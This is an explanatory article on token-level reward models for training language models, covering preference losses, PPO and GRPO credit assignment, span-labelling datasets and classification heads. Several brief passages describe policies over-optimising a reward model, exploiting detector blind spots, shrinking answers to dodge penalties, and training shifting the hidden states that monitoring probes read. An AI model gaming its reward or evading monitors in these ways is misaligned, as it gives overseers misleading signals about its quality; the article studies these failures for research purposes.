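# Token-Level Reward Models for Fine-Grained Feedback on Long Language-Model Outputs

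## How a reward model trains a language model

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's text so that training can make high-scoring text more likely. Developers use reward models when no program can check an answer, for instance to make a chatbot more helpful or its summaries more accurate. Most reward models give a complete response a single whole-response score. A token-level reward model scores smaller pieces, down to single words, so that an error in the fourth sentence can lower only that sentence's score. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

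### Tokens and hidden states

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it through many layers, mixing in information from other positions in the text. The resulting vector at each position is that token's hidden state. A small final layer uses hidden states to compute the output, such as a prediction of the next token or a score for the whole text.

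In an encoder-only model, a token's hidden state can depend on the text both before and after it, while in a decoder model it can depend only on that token and the text before it. Chatbots are decoder models because they write from left to right and have no later text to use. When a decoder is used for scoring, the hidden state at the tenth token holds no information about the eleventh, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the complete response.

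### Learning a score from comparisons

A standard reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how these pairs were collected for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The judgements are noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

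To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, it assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that observed preferences reflect those strengths imperfectly. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

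$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the response that people actually preferred.

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is about 0.73. If the annotator did prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then changes the network's weights to raise the preferred output's score relative to the other's. The strength of this push is one minus the probability the model gave the true outcome, so it is about 0.27 if the annotator preferred A and 0.73 if the annotator preferred B.

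The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability and loss as scores of 1.5 and 0.5, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also leaves out why B lost. The training example is the same whether B had one wrong date in an otherwise excellent page or was poor throughout.

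### One score, read at the last token

Developers usually build a reward model from a decoder language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that produces one number, and apply this new layer to the hidden state of the last token, normally a special end-of-text marker.

The same layer can also produce a score at every other position, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the final score, and developers discard the rest. Nikulkov (2026) tested the discarded scores in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. He trained standard reward models on seven backbones (the pretrained networks underneath the scoring layer), with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often each model ranked the better response of a pair higher. The models were right 84% to 94% of the time using the score at the final token, and 48% to 60% of the time using the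 score halfway through each response, where chance is 50%.

Some drop is expected because half a response provides less evidence than a whole one. But Nikulkov raised the midpoint figure for every backbone by also training the earlier positions, so the missing evidence can't explain the whole drop. The standard recipe leaves those positions untrained, so plotting a standard reward model's output token by token to find a bad sentence mostly shows noise.

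### From a score to an update

With the reward model trained and frozen, the loop is short. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. For each token the adjustment has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $a_t$ is the token the policy produced at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the text before it. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $a_t$ more likely after $s_t$. The multiplier $A_t$ is the *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger. Training can treat tokens differently according to their effect on the score only through $A_t$, and the main algorithms differ in how they compute it.

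Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the most common algorithm used with learned reward models, according to Nikulkov. It trains an additional large network, the value model, to predict the response's final score at every token. The advantage then measures how much better or worse the result is than that prediction. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value model from the reward model, a natural choice because the two models have similar tasks. PPO also limits the size of each update by tracking the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the policy generated the response. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, the token contributes nothing more to the update.

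Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and does without the value model, which saves a good deal of memory. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the three most common gases in Earth's atmosphere, and four responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.27, so the advantages are roughly +0.93, +0.56, +0.19 and −1.67. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage.

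PPO and GRPO usually include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model learned from a limited set of text, so a policy optimised hard enough against it will find odd text that scores well without being good. The penalty for each token is proportional to $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{init}})$, the log of the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability under the starting model. PPO implementations typically subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. Ouyang and colleagues added it to stop the policy from over-optimising the reward model, and Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, added it to keep the text fluent. The penalty has since become less common, and Lambert reports that many developers switch it off when training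 models to reason on problems with checkable answers. Although it varies from token to token, it measures only distance from the starting model and doesn't show which words were wrong.

### The credit assignment problem

The response that scored 0.2 might be this one, adapted from an example in Wu and colleagues: "Nitrogen makes up about 78 per cent of dry air. Oxygen makes up about 21 per cent. The third most common gas is carbon dioxide." The first two sentences are correct, but the third is false because argon is far more plentiful than carbon dioxide. GRPO still applies the same weight of −1.67 to every token, so the update makes "nitrogen", "78" and "oxygen" less likely in those positions, along with "carbon dioxide".

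Deciding which tokens are responsible for a good or bad result is called the credit assignment problem. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, attributes it to the reward model typically giving feedback only after the response is complete. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO gives every position in a response the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end and training does not discount later rewards. Under these conditions, GRPO can rank responses against each other but not the tokens within a response.

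Training on whole-response scores works to some extent, as InstructGPT's improvement on its predecessor shows. It works because undeserved penalties tend to cancel over enough samples. The nitrogen sentence also appears in the responses that scored 0.9 and 0.8, where training makes it more likely, while the carbon dioxide sentence appears mostly in responses that score badly. The basic estimate underlying these methods is unbiased but has high variance, so they need more samples.

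Penalizing a whole response for an error should do the most harm when the response is long and the error is small. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors were in answers to financial questions, which had to be based on supplied figures. Hallucinated tokens, those the supplied evidence did not support, made up an average of 2.77% of a response, with a median of 1.87%. Yet when the policy wrote eight responses to a question, at least one contained a hallucination 94.7% of the time. Penalties are therefore frequent, and most of each penalty falls on text without errors. Li and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way may learn to write shorter and more cautious answers, because saying less reliably avoids penalties.

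With GRPO, the policy also learns nothing from a prompt if the score is pass or fail and all eight responses fail. Each score then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero, even though a reader could point to the faulty words in all eight responses.

PPO is more precise because its value model makes a separate prediction at each token. Suppose the value model predicts 0.65 throughout the two correct sentences and drops to 0.2 at the word "carbon". One way to compute the advantage is to subtract the prediction before each token from the final score. Every token up to and including "carbon" then gets −0.45, so most of the penalty falls on the correct sentences. Another way is to use the change in the prediction from one token to the next. The correct sentences then get zero and only "carbon" gets −0.45, as it should. Practical versions of PPO blend the two methods.

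This result depends on the value model's estimate dropping at the right word, which is difficult to achieve. The value model is trained on the same whole-response scores, so it has to learn from many complete responses which words tend to lower the score. Lambert notes that researchers have yet to establish best practices for training a value model from a language model. Under GRPO, one low score lowers the probability of all three sentences, and PPO avoids this only to the extent that its value model is accurate.

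Researchers have not settled how much weight each token should get. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes spreading one outcome over all tokens as the current default. In October 2026, Hu, Zhu and colleagues still treated the proper weight of each token under GRPO as an open question in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. They improved on GRPO in all four of their test settings by weighting tokens unequally. Their method redistributes a score given to the whole response, whereas fine-grained feedback provides more information by attaching labels or scores to its parts.

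### Error detectors and reward models

Many of the networks that can supply such scores come from research on finding errors, which does not involve training a policy. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, which takes a problem and a solution and gives each token of the solution a score between 0 and 1, higher where an error is more likely. A threshold of 0.5 turns the scores into highlighted passages. Min and colleagues also used the scores to choose among ten candidate solutions and to show another model where its mistake probably lay. In all these uses TokenHD is a detector, and the weights of the model that wrote the solution do not change.

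The same network becomes a token-level reward model when developers reverse the sign of those numbers and use them in a policy update, because a reward model is defined by its use in training rather than its architecture. Wu and colleagues turned Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), into a reward model for their whole-response baseline by using one minus the score as the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as reward models. Probes are small classifiers that work on a model's hidden states, and developers more often use them to monitor a model in operation.

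A detector's blind spots can do more harm when it is used as a reward model. During detection, a blind spot causes some errors to be missed but doesn't make them more common. During training, the policy moves toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including flaws it misses, so a flaw that was rare in testing can become common in the policy's output. Probes carry another risk, because training could also change the hidden states they read. Prasad and colleagues computed their training rewards from the hidden states of the original, frozen model instead of the policy's own.

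## What gets labelled: spans, sentences, claims and tokens

A token-level reward model usually learns which text to penalise from labelled examples, and each label has three parts. The *unit* is the text the label covers, from a single token up to the whole response. The *error type* is the kind of fault, such as a false statement or an irrelevant remark. The *value* is the judgement on the unit, often "error" or "no error" and sometimes a grade of severity.

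In the example about atmospheric gases, an annotator could mark only the words "carbon dioxide" as a factual error, or the whole sentence "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide." Both labels are correct, but the sentence label also marks the six other words as bad, though they contain no error.

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced a detailed labelling scheme called Scarecrow. Crowd workers read paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens, most of them written by GPT-2, GPT-3 and a similar model. For each problem they found, they selected a span (a run of consecutive words), chose one of ten types, rated the severity from 1 (almost no impact) to 3 (almost ruins the text) and wrote an explanation. Dou and colleagues asked for the smallest span that contained the problem, because researchers can later widen a narrow label to the surrounding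 sentence but can't narrow a wide one.

The right unit depends partly on the error type. In Scarecrow, more abstract error types had longer spans on average. Technical jargon spans were mostly single words, while violations of common sense covered phrases and text that strayed from the prompt covered longer passages.

### Human labels: QA-FEEDBACK

Wu and colleagues gave each error type its own unit of text in QA-FEEDBACK, the dataset they built to train reward models for long answers. The questions come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, and each is paired with Wikipedia passages that the answer should rely on. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5-large on 1,000 of the questions and had it answer the rest. Workers then annotated one response to each of 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions.

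The workers highlighted faulty spans, keeping them as short as possible, and sorted them into five categories: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, and incoherent. Wu and colleagues merged these into two error types: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which a reader can spot without the passages, and inconsistent or unverifiable facts, which a reader needs the passages to spot. A third type, missing information, applied only to the response as a whole.

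Each span could have only one error type, and irrelevance took priority. If a response about a Canadian prime minister included an unrelated treaty and gave the wrong date for it, the worker marked the passage as irrelevant and did not check the date. This saved work, but an irrelevant sentence without a factual label could still be false. Wu and colleagues therefore excluded sentences marked only with relevance-type errors from the training data for their factual reward model. Relevance-type errors made up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%, but the factual share would probably have been higher if workers had checked everything.

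The relevance labels also depend on one person's idea of a good answer. Workers saw a human-written reference answer, and background information counted as relevant only if that answer used it. Wu and colleagues included the reference to make their comparison with models trained on human-written answers fair, but note that the annotation method does not require one.

Two workers independently annotated 300 of the examples. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether a larger unit contained one. Wu and colleagues chose their units on that basis:

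| Error type | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% |

A sub-sentence here is a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons. If a marked span overlapped a unit at all, the whole unit counted as containing the error.

These are raw percentages, so they include agreement by chance. In the data prepared for the reward models, about 48% of sub-sentences had a relevance-type error, and two workers guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Workers judged 75% of responses incomplete, and guessing at that rate would produce agreement about 63% of the time. By this rough calculation, the 83% for relevance is stronger evidence of shared judgement than the 85% for completeness. Chance agreement on facts is harder to estimate because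 workers skipped the text they had marked as irrelevant.

Other researchers have had the same trouble with boundaries. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between human annotators' error spans in machine translations reached an F1 score of at most 0.51. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of marked text that is really wrong) with recall (the share of wrong text that the annotator marked). In *MisSpans* (2026), annotators of false statements in fake news agreed far more often when agreement did not require identical spans. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), annotators sometimes identified the same unsupported claim in a research paper but highlighted different amounts of text.

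Models also misplace span boundaries. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares spans predicted by GPT-5-mini with spans marked by people. The model's spans were on average 23 words too long when it marked too much and 31 words too short when it marked too little. Differences of that size can cover a whole sentence, so a strict token-by-token comparison can make a detector appear to have missed an error it found.

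Larger units remove much of this disagreement, but they don't help when an annotator overlooks an error. Dou and colleagues found that most errors their workers marked were real, but that each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing a given error. They therefore had ten workers annotate every paragraph. Even so, depending on the error type, only 12% to 61% of the tokens that at least one worker marked got the same label from a second worker. Most QA-FEEDBACK responses had a single annotator, so some of their "no error" labels are probably oversights. Wu and colleagues limited the problem by choosing 15 workers from about 70 applicants' test submissions and monitoring their work throughout.

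For the fine-grained annotation, workers marked the errors in one response and rewrote it to correct them. This took about 6 minutes per question and cost $1.65 on average, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, pay for the whole set came to roughly $5,500. Wu and colleagues also had the same workers compare four responses per question in six pairs, which took the same time and cost the same amount. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The two kinds of annotation may not cost the same for much longer texts, since the human-written answers in this dataset averaged only 65 words. Wu and colleagues released the annotations in June 2023.

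### Labels from edits

A language model can produce labels more cheaply by correcting a response, because the words it changes indicate where the faults were. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for testing training methods. It keeps only the worse response of each pair and has Claude-2, an Anthropic model, make it more helpful with as few changes as possible. Tokens that differ between the two versions are labelled worse in the original and better in the edit, and unchanged tokens are neutral.

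In one example, the prompt asks for the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust and the response lists oxygen, silicon and iron. The edited version replaces iron with aluminium, which identifies the mistake. It also replaces a later sentence about the uses of iron with one about aluminium. That sentence was not necessarily false, but it no longer fitted the corrected list.

These labels have a unit and a value but no error type, and their quality depends on the quality of the edits. Xu and colleagues assume that every edit is an improvement, but some of the edits in their examples are mostly matters of taste. In an explanation of a machine-learning method, Claude-2 changed "fake" to "artificially generated" and added a closing sentence about the quality of synthetic data. The original wording was not an error, but a reward model trained on this pair would learn to score "fake" below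 its replacement. Xu and colleagues did not report whether people checked how many edits fixed real faults.

Additions cause a different problem, because the original has no token to label for a missing sentence. They also make the two versions harder to compare. Xu and colleagues' formula counts a token as changed if the two versions have different tokens at the same position. This works when one token replaces another, but an inserted word shifts everything after it by at least one position, so nearly all the later text would count as changed unless a program first aligned the matching passages.

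Researchers can also start with good text and add errors. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) uses FAVA, a dataset of summaries with deliberately inserted mistakes, such as "October" in place of "November". Each altered token gets the label 0 and every other token gets 1. These labels are unlikely to be wrong, because whoever inserted an error knows where it is.

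Huang and colleagues trained three language models to predict the labels, then measured the factual accuracy of the summaries those models wrote. To test whether the labels mattered, they repeated the training with random ones. Accuracy dropped substantially for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-8B still improved on its starting point, so at least part of its benefit did not come from the labels' information about which tokens were wrong.

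Inserted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which tests models on long image captions, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored a token-level F1 of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. A model's own mistake tends to fit the surrounding text, while an inserted error sits in text that is otherwise clean. The models ranked similarly on both kinds of error, so corrupted text is useful for choosing between detectors even though it greatly overstates how well they work. This gives a reason to test reward models trained on corrupted text on natural errors too, although the experiment did not involve such training.

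### Labels from checked claims

In BALTO, Li and colleagues avoid artificial errors by labelling the policy's own responses during training. Their evaluator is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. It extracts the checkable claims in a response, mostly statements about names, numbers, dates and relations, and compares each one with the source documents. A claim counts as incorrect if the documents contradict it or don't contain it. For every incorrect claim, the evaluator copies out the shortest piece of text responsible for the error.

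An ordinary program turns that piece of text into token labels. It searches the response for an exact match and, if that fails, searches again ignoring differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. It then finds the tokens that overlap the match. If a response states that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the percentage is wrong, the tokens in "11.4%" get −1 and the rest of the claim gets 0. Tokens in supported claims get +1, and text outside any checkable claim gets 0. BALTO later weights the positive and negative tokens so that they balance within each response.

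Narrowing a claim this way is simplest when the source gives a different figure. If the source doesn't mention revenue, no single word is clearly the mistake. When the evaluator can't reliably isolate the faulty part, BALTO gives the whole claim −1.

Training with the narrower labels gave much better results. Li and colleagues scored the trained policy on financial questions by multiplying the share of responses free of hallucinations by the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. The policy scored 53.6 with the narrow labels and 38.6 when training penalised every token of an incorrect claim.

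To check the labels, Li and colleagues had people annotate 90 samples, 30 from each of three datasets, and compared the evaluator's work with theirs:

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging a claim to be hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Locating the wrong tokens | 94.6% | 89.8% |

The weakest figure, 81.3%, means that almost one in five claims the evaluator called hallucinated was supported. The figures for locating tokens don't include these false alarms, because Li and colleagues measured that step only on claims the evaluator had correctly called hallucinated. Multiplying the two precision figures suggests that about 77% of penalised tokens are wrong, assuming the false alarms involve about as many tokens as the true ones. With only 90 samples, all these rates are approximate.

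False alarms are harmful because they train the policy to avoid correct statements. When Li and colleagues deliberately relabelled 20% of the faithful tokens as hallucinated, the score fell from 53.6 to 33.2. Removing 20% of the hallucination labels lowered it only to 48.7. The comparison is uneven, though, because hallucinated tokens are rare in this dataset. The first change therefore probably affected many more tokens than the second, and more than the evaluator mislabels by itself.

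It is still unclear how well language models can replace human annotators on other tasks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) tests models on marking errors in text generated from data, translation errors and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with people overall, although they could match the agreement among crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. In the translation study, people agreed with one another more than with the models on most measures. BALTO's evaluator has an easier task in one respect, because it always has source documents to check against. It also ignores faults such as irrelevance. Li and colleagues warn that it may mislabel implicit claims and reasoning that spans distant parts of a text.

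### Errors without a location

Token labels assume that an error has a specific location in the response. One way to test this is to ask whether an editor could fix the error by changing only one stretch of text. An editor could easily fix a wrong percentage this way, but not some other common faults.

An omission has no location in the response, because none of the existing words are wrong and the missing fact could often be added in several different places. Wu and colleagues instead had workers select the sentences in the source passage whose information the response should have included. Of these sentences, 31% contained a missing answer, 42% important background and 27% minor background. *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, likewise defines an omission by a span that is in the input but not in the output. A mark on the source shows what is missing, but it doesn't identify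 a token to penalise in training. BALTO's evaluator can't detect omissions, because it starts from the claims that a response makes.

A repetition has a location, but convention partly determines it. Dou and colleagues give the example "Merchants worry about poor service or service that is bad." Deleting either phrase would fix the sentence, but annotators mark the later one because the earlier phrase was fine until the repetition appeared. The convention also suits decoder models, because only the later phrase's hidden states can reflect the repetition. In Scarecrow and QA-FEEDBACK, workers also identified the earlier text, so the label records what the marked span repeats.

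When two sentences contradict each other, the error lies in the relation between them, so it has no single location to label. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, a shopping centre plans to furlough hundreds of employees and, in the next sentence, has no plans to restrict working hours. Scarecrow's workers marked the later statement as the error and the earlier one as its antecedent. But if the later statement is the true one, penalising it would train the policy to drop correct information. If a source document shows which sentence is false, that sentence can get an ordinary factual label, whether it comes first or second. Without a source, an annotator can tell that the pair is inconsistent but not which sentence to penalise.

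Some datasets simplify this by assigning the contradiction to one sentence. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes ContraDoc, in which each contradictory document has exactly one sentence labelled as conflicting. These labels are enough to test whether a model notices the conflict, but not to determine which statement is true.

People also find contradictions hard to spot. Dou and colleagues compared each worker's labels with the combined labels of the other nine who had read the same paragraph. A single worker had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.35 for repetitions, but only 0.51 and 0.09 for contradictions. Comparing one person's labels with those of nine others is bound to give low recall, but the gap between the two error types is still large. These paragraphs were at most 145 tokens long, and contradictions between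 distant sections of a long report are likely to be even harder to spot.

Annotators usually can't mark poor overall structure at one place in the text. A report might give its conclusion before the evidence, or split one argument across three sections, even though every sentence is true, relevant and clear. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about text that is fluent locally but disconnected as a whole. To fix such a report, an editor has to move text around, and there are often several equally good ways to do it. Annotators can mark some structural faults, such as a single misplaced paragraph. *HAD* has a category called structural incoherence, but it covers faults such as wrong conjunctions and meaningless repetition, most of which annotators can mark where they occur.

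The human-labelled datasets contain little evidence about structure because their texts are short. Only about 1% of the errors workers marked in QA-FEEDBACK were incoherence. Dou and colleagues limited their texts to one paragraph partly to avoid faults in the wider narrative. *ReportLogic* (2026) judges the organisation of long research reports by comparing two complete reports and choosing the one with the clearer overall order. This produces a preference between whole responses, the kind of label a standard reward model learns from.

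## How a classification head assigns a label to each segment or token

Token-level reward models learn from labeled responses to predict labels for new ones. Most have two parts. The backbone turns the input into one hidden state per token, and the classification head, a small layer on top, turns a hidden state into a score for each class, such as "error" and "no error". The two main designs differ in whether the head reads every hidden state or only a few.

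### A separator before each segment

The reward models that Wu and colleagues trained on QA-FEEDBACK use one hidden state per segment. The relevance model's input is the question followed by the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. The answer about atmospheric gases has three sentences and no commas or semicolons, so it would get three separators. The backbone, Longformer-base, computes a hidden state for every token, but the classification head uses only the three at the separators. It uses each one to predict whether the sub-sentence that follows contains an error.

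The classification head can read a segment's label from the separator before it because Longformer is an encoder-only model, so the separator's hidden state can draw on the words that follow. The separator has no meaning of its own, so training can turn its hidden state into a summary of the next segment. In a decoder model, a separator placed before a segment would hold no information about that segment, so developers would have to put the separator at the end.

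The head is a single linear layer. For the separator before segment $j$, with hidden state $h_j$, it computes two numbers called logits:

$$(z_{\text{error}}, z_{\text{ok}}) = W h_j + b$$

Here $W$ is a grid of learned weights with two rows, one for each class, and $b$ is a pair of learned constants. The softmax function then turns the logits into two probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j(\text{error}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{error}}}}{e^{z_{\text{error}}} + e^{z_{\text{ok}}}}$$

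The loss for the segment is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head assigned to the annotator's label. Only the separators have target labels and contribute to the loss, so training changes the hidden states of ordinary words only through their effect on the separators. Each segment therefore counts once, regardless of its length.

The factuality model works the same way on whole sentences, but its input also includes the Wikipedia passages, placed between the question and the answer. Without them, the model could learn only what false sentences tend to look like. A reader can spot irrelevance without the passages, so Wu and colleagues left them out of the relevance model's input. The shorter input also cut the training time from two hours to one on a single GPU.

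Completeness needs a different head, because a missing fact has no segment of its own. Wu and colleagues trained a layer to give the whole response a single score, using pairs of responses and the same kind of loss as a standard reward model. They cite earlier work in which comparing complete texts was more reliable than classifying each one as good or bad. A yes-or-no label would also have provided little information, since workers had judged three-quarters of the responses incomplete.

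Wu and colleagues built the pairs without further human comparisons. They matched every sub-sentence of each worker's corrected response to the most similar sentence in the passages, which gave a list of the source sentences a complete answer should draw on. They made the same kind of list for four new responses from the policy and used the lists to decide which of two responses left out less. This produced 6,821 pairs. When they checked 50 of the matches by hand, more than 90% were correct.

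### A label for every token

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) instead applies the head to every token of the answer. Its training data came from RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the unsupported spans in these responses. In one example, the supplied passage describes the third quartile as splitting off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data. The response has "highest 75%", and the annotator marked just those two words.

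The detector reads the source documents, the question and the answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. Its backbone is ModernBERT, another encoder-only model. During training, each answer token has a target of 1 if it lies in a marked span and 0 otherwise. Kovács and Recski masked the document and question tokens out of the loss. Without this mask, much of the loss would come from unannotated text. The answer's hidden states can still include information from the documents.

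A program turns the output back into spans by keeping the tokens with an error probability above 0.5 and merging adjacent ones. If "highest" scores 0.7, "75%" scores 0.9 and "of" scores 0.2, the span is "highest 75%". No one has to split the answer into sentences first, and the marked text can be as short as the error.

The drawback is that neighbouring scores can disagree. One token at 0.4 in the middle of a false clause splits the span in two, and a stray 0.6 elsewhere creates a one-word span. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a smoothing step. Its detector runs an open model on the answer twice, with and without the source documents, and a small network scores each token from the change in its hidden state. The smoothing step then recomputes each token's score from the whole sequence, assuming that adjacent tokens usually share a label (with a probability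 of 0.993 in the main token-level test). This lowers isolated high scores and turns a run of high scores with one dip into a single span.

Rare labels are a second difficulty. In the financial answers that Li and colleagues studied for BALTO, fewer than 3% of tokens were hallucinated, so a head can reach a low average loss by giving nearly every token a low error score. In TokenHD, Min and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the "error" part of the loss by the share of tokens without errors, and the "no error" part by the share with errors. If 3% of a solution's tokens are wrong, each wrong token counts about 32 times as much as a correct one. When the rate of false alarms on clean solutions was held equal, this weighting improved detection on all four of their mathematics tests.

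Prasad and colleagues used two probes as classification heads to label spans of text, a compromise between fixed segments and single tokens. The first probe finds spans that make a checkable claim, and the second classifies each span as hallucinated or supported. The first probe replaces the sentence splitter, so the segments follow the claims rather than the punctuation. They trained both probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the claims.

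### From logits to a reward

A policy update requires a number, and developers can get different numbers from the same head. Suppose the head's logits at the separator before "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide" are 0.9 for "error" and −0.5 for "no error". The difference is 1.4, so the probability of an error is $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, or about 0.80, and the probability of no error is about 0.20.

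Wu and colleagues used only the more likely class. A segment earned +1 if the head predicted "no error" and −1 if it predicted "error", so this sentence gets −1. A second option is to use the probability of no error directly, which gives 0.20. The third is to rescale that probability to run from −1 to 1:

$$r = 2p(\text{no error}) - 1$$

This gives −0.60. The table adds invented probabilities for the two correct sentences, including one on which the head is unsure:

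| Sentence | Probability of error | Plus or minus one | Probability of no error | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, 78% (true) | 0.05 | +1 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Oxygen, 21% (true) | 0.52 | −1 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| Carbon dioxide third (false) | 0.80 | −1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

The first method rounds the head's almost even split on the oxygen sentence, so the policy gets the same penalty for this true sentence as for the false one. With either of the other methods, an uncertain label has less effect than a confident one.

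The rewards in the second and third columns always rank sentences in the same order, but they can train different behaviour because responses vary in length. A probability is never negative, so each additional sentence adds to the total, and even the false one adds 0.20. With the rescaled reward, a sentence adds to the total only if the head predicts that it is more likely right than wrong.

*TLCR* (2024) applies the rescaled version to every token. The labels come from minimal edits, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, except that GPT-4 receives both responses in a preference pair before it rewrites the rejected one. A program aligns the original and rewritten versions by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, so an inserted word doesn't change the labels of the tokens after it. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced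 get a target of 0, tokens it added get 1, and unchanged tokens get 0.5. The reward model, a classifier with Llama-2-7B as its backbone, learns to predict each token's target from the prompt and the text up to that token. On held-out data, it matched GPT-4's labels 81.4% of the time.

*TLCR* tested the effect of rounding directly by training one policy with the rescaled confidence as the reward and another with fixed values of +1, −1 or, when the classifier was unsure, 0. The confidence-trained policy averaged 5.04 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, compared with 4.89 for the fixed-value policy and 4.68 for PPO with a whole-response score. On another test, GPT-4 preferred the confidence-trained policy's answers to the fixed-value policy's 61% of the time. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, but five human annotators agreed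 with the ranking. When they chose the best of four models' responses, they picked the confidence-trained policy's 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Two further runs used rewards of only one sign. Removing the negative rewards led the policy to write longer responses, which collected more positive tokens, while removing the positive rewards led to shorter ones, which contained fewer negative tokens. This supports the concern about using raw probabilities as rewards, since they also have only one sign.

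Rescaled confidence doesn't distinguish neutral tokens from those the classifier is uncertain whether to label good or bad. In *TLCR*, both score near 0.5 and so receive a reward near zero. That is sensible for neutral tokens, but it also means that errors the classifier is uncertain about receive almost no penalty.

### Three ways to measure accuracy

The simplest measure of a head is the share of tokens it labels correctly. When errors are rare, this measure is close to useless. Take a response of 200 tokens in which one five-token phrase is wrong, and compare four possible outputs:

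| Tokens marked as errors | Token accuracy | F1 on error tokens | Finds that the response has an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five wrong tokens | 100% | 1.0 | Yes |
| The whole 15-token sentence around them | 95% | 0.5 | Yes |
| Five correct tokens elsewhere | 95% | 0 | Yes |
| None | 97.5% | 0 | No |

A head that marks nothing scores higher on token accuracy than one that marks the whole sentence containing an error, if most of that sentence's tokens are correct. Researchers therefore usually report F1 for the error class, which ignores correct tokens that the head leaves unmarked. F1 can't measure performance on a response with no errors, so Min and colleagues score those responses separately, by the share of tokens the detector leaves unmarked.

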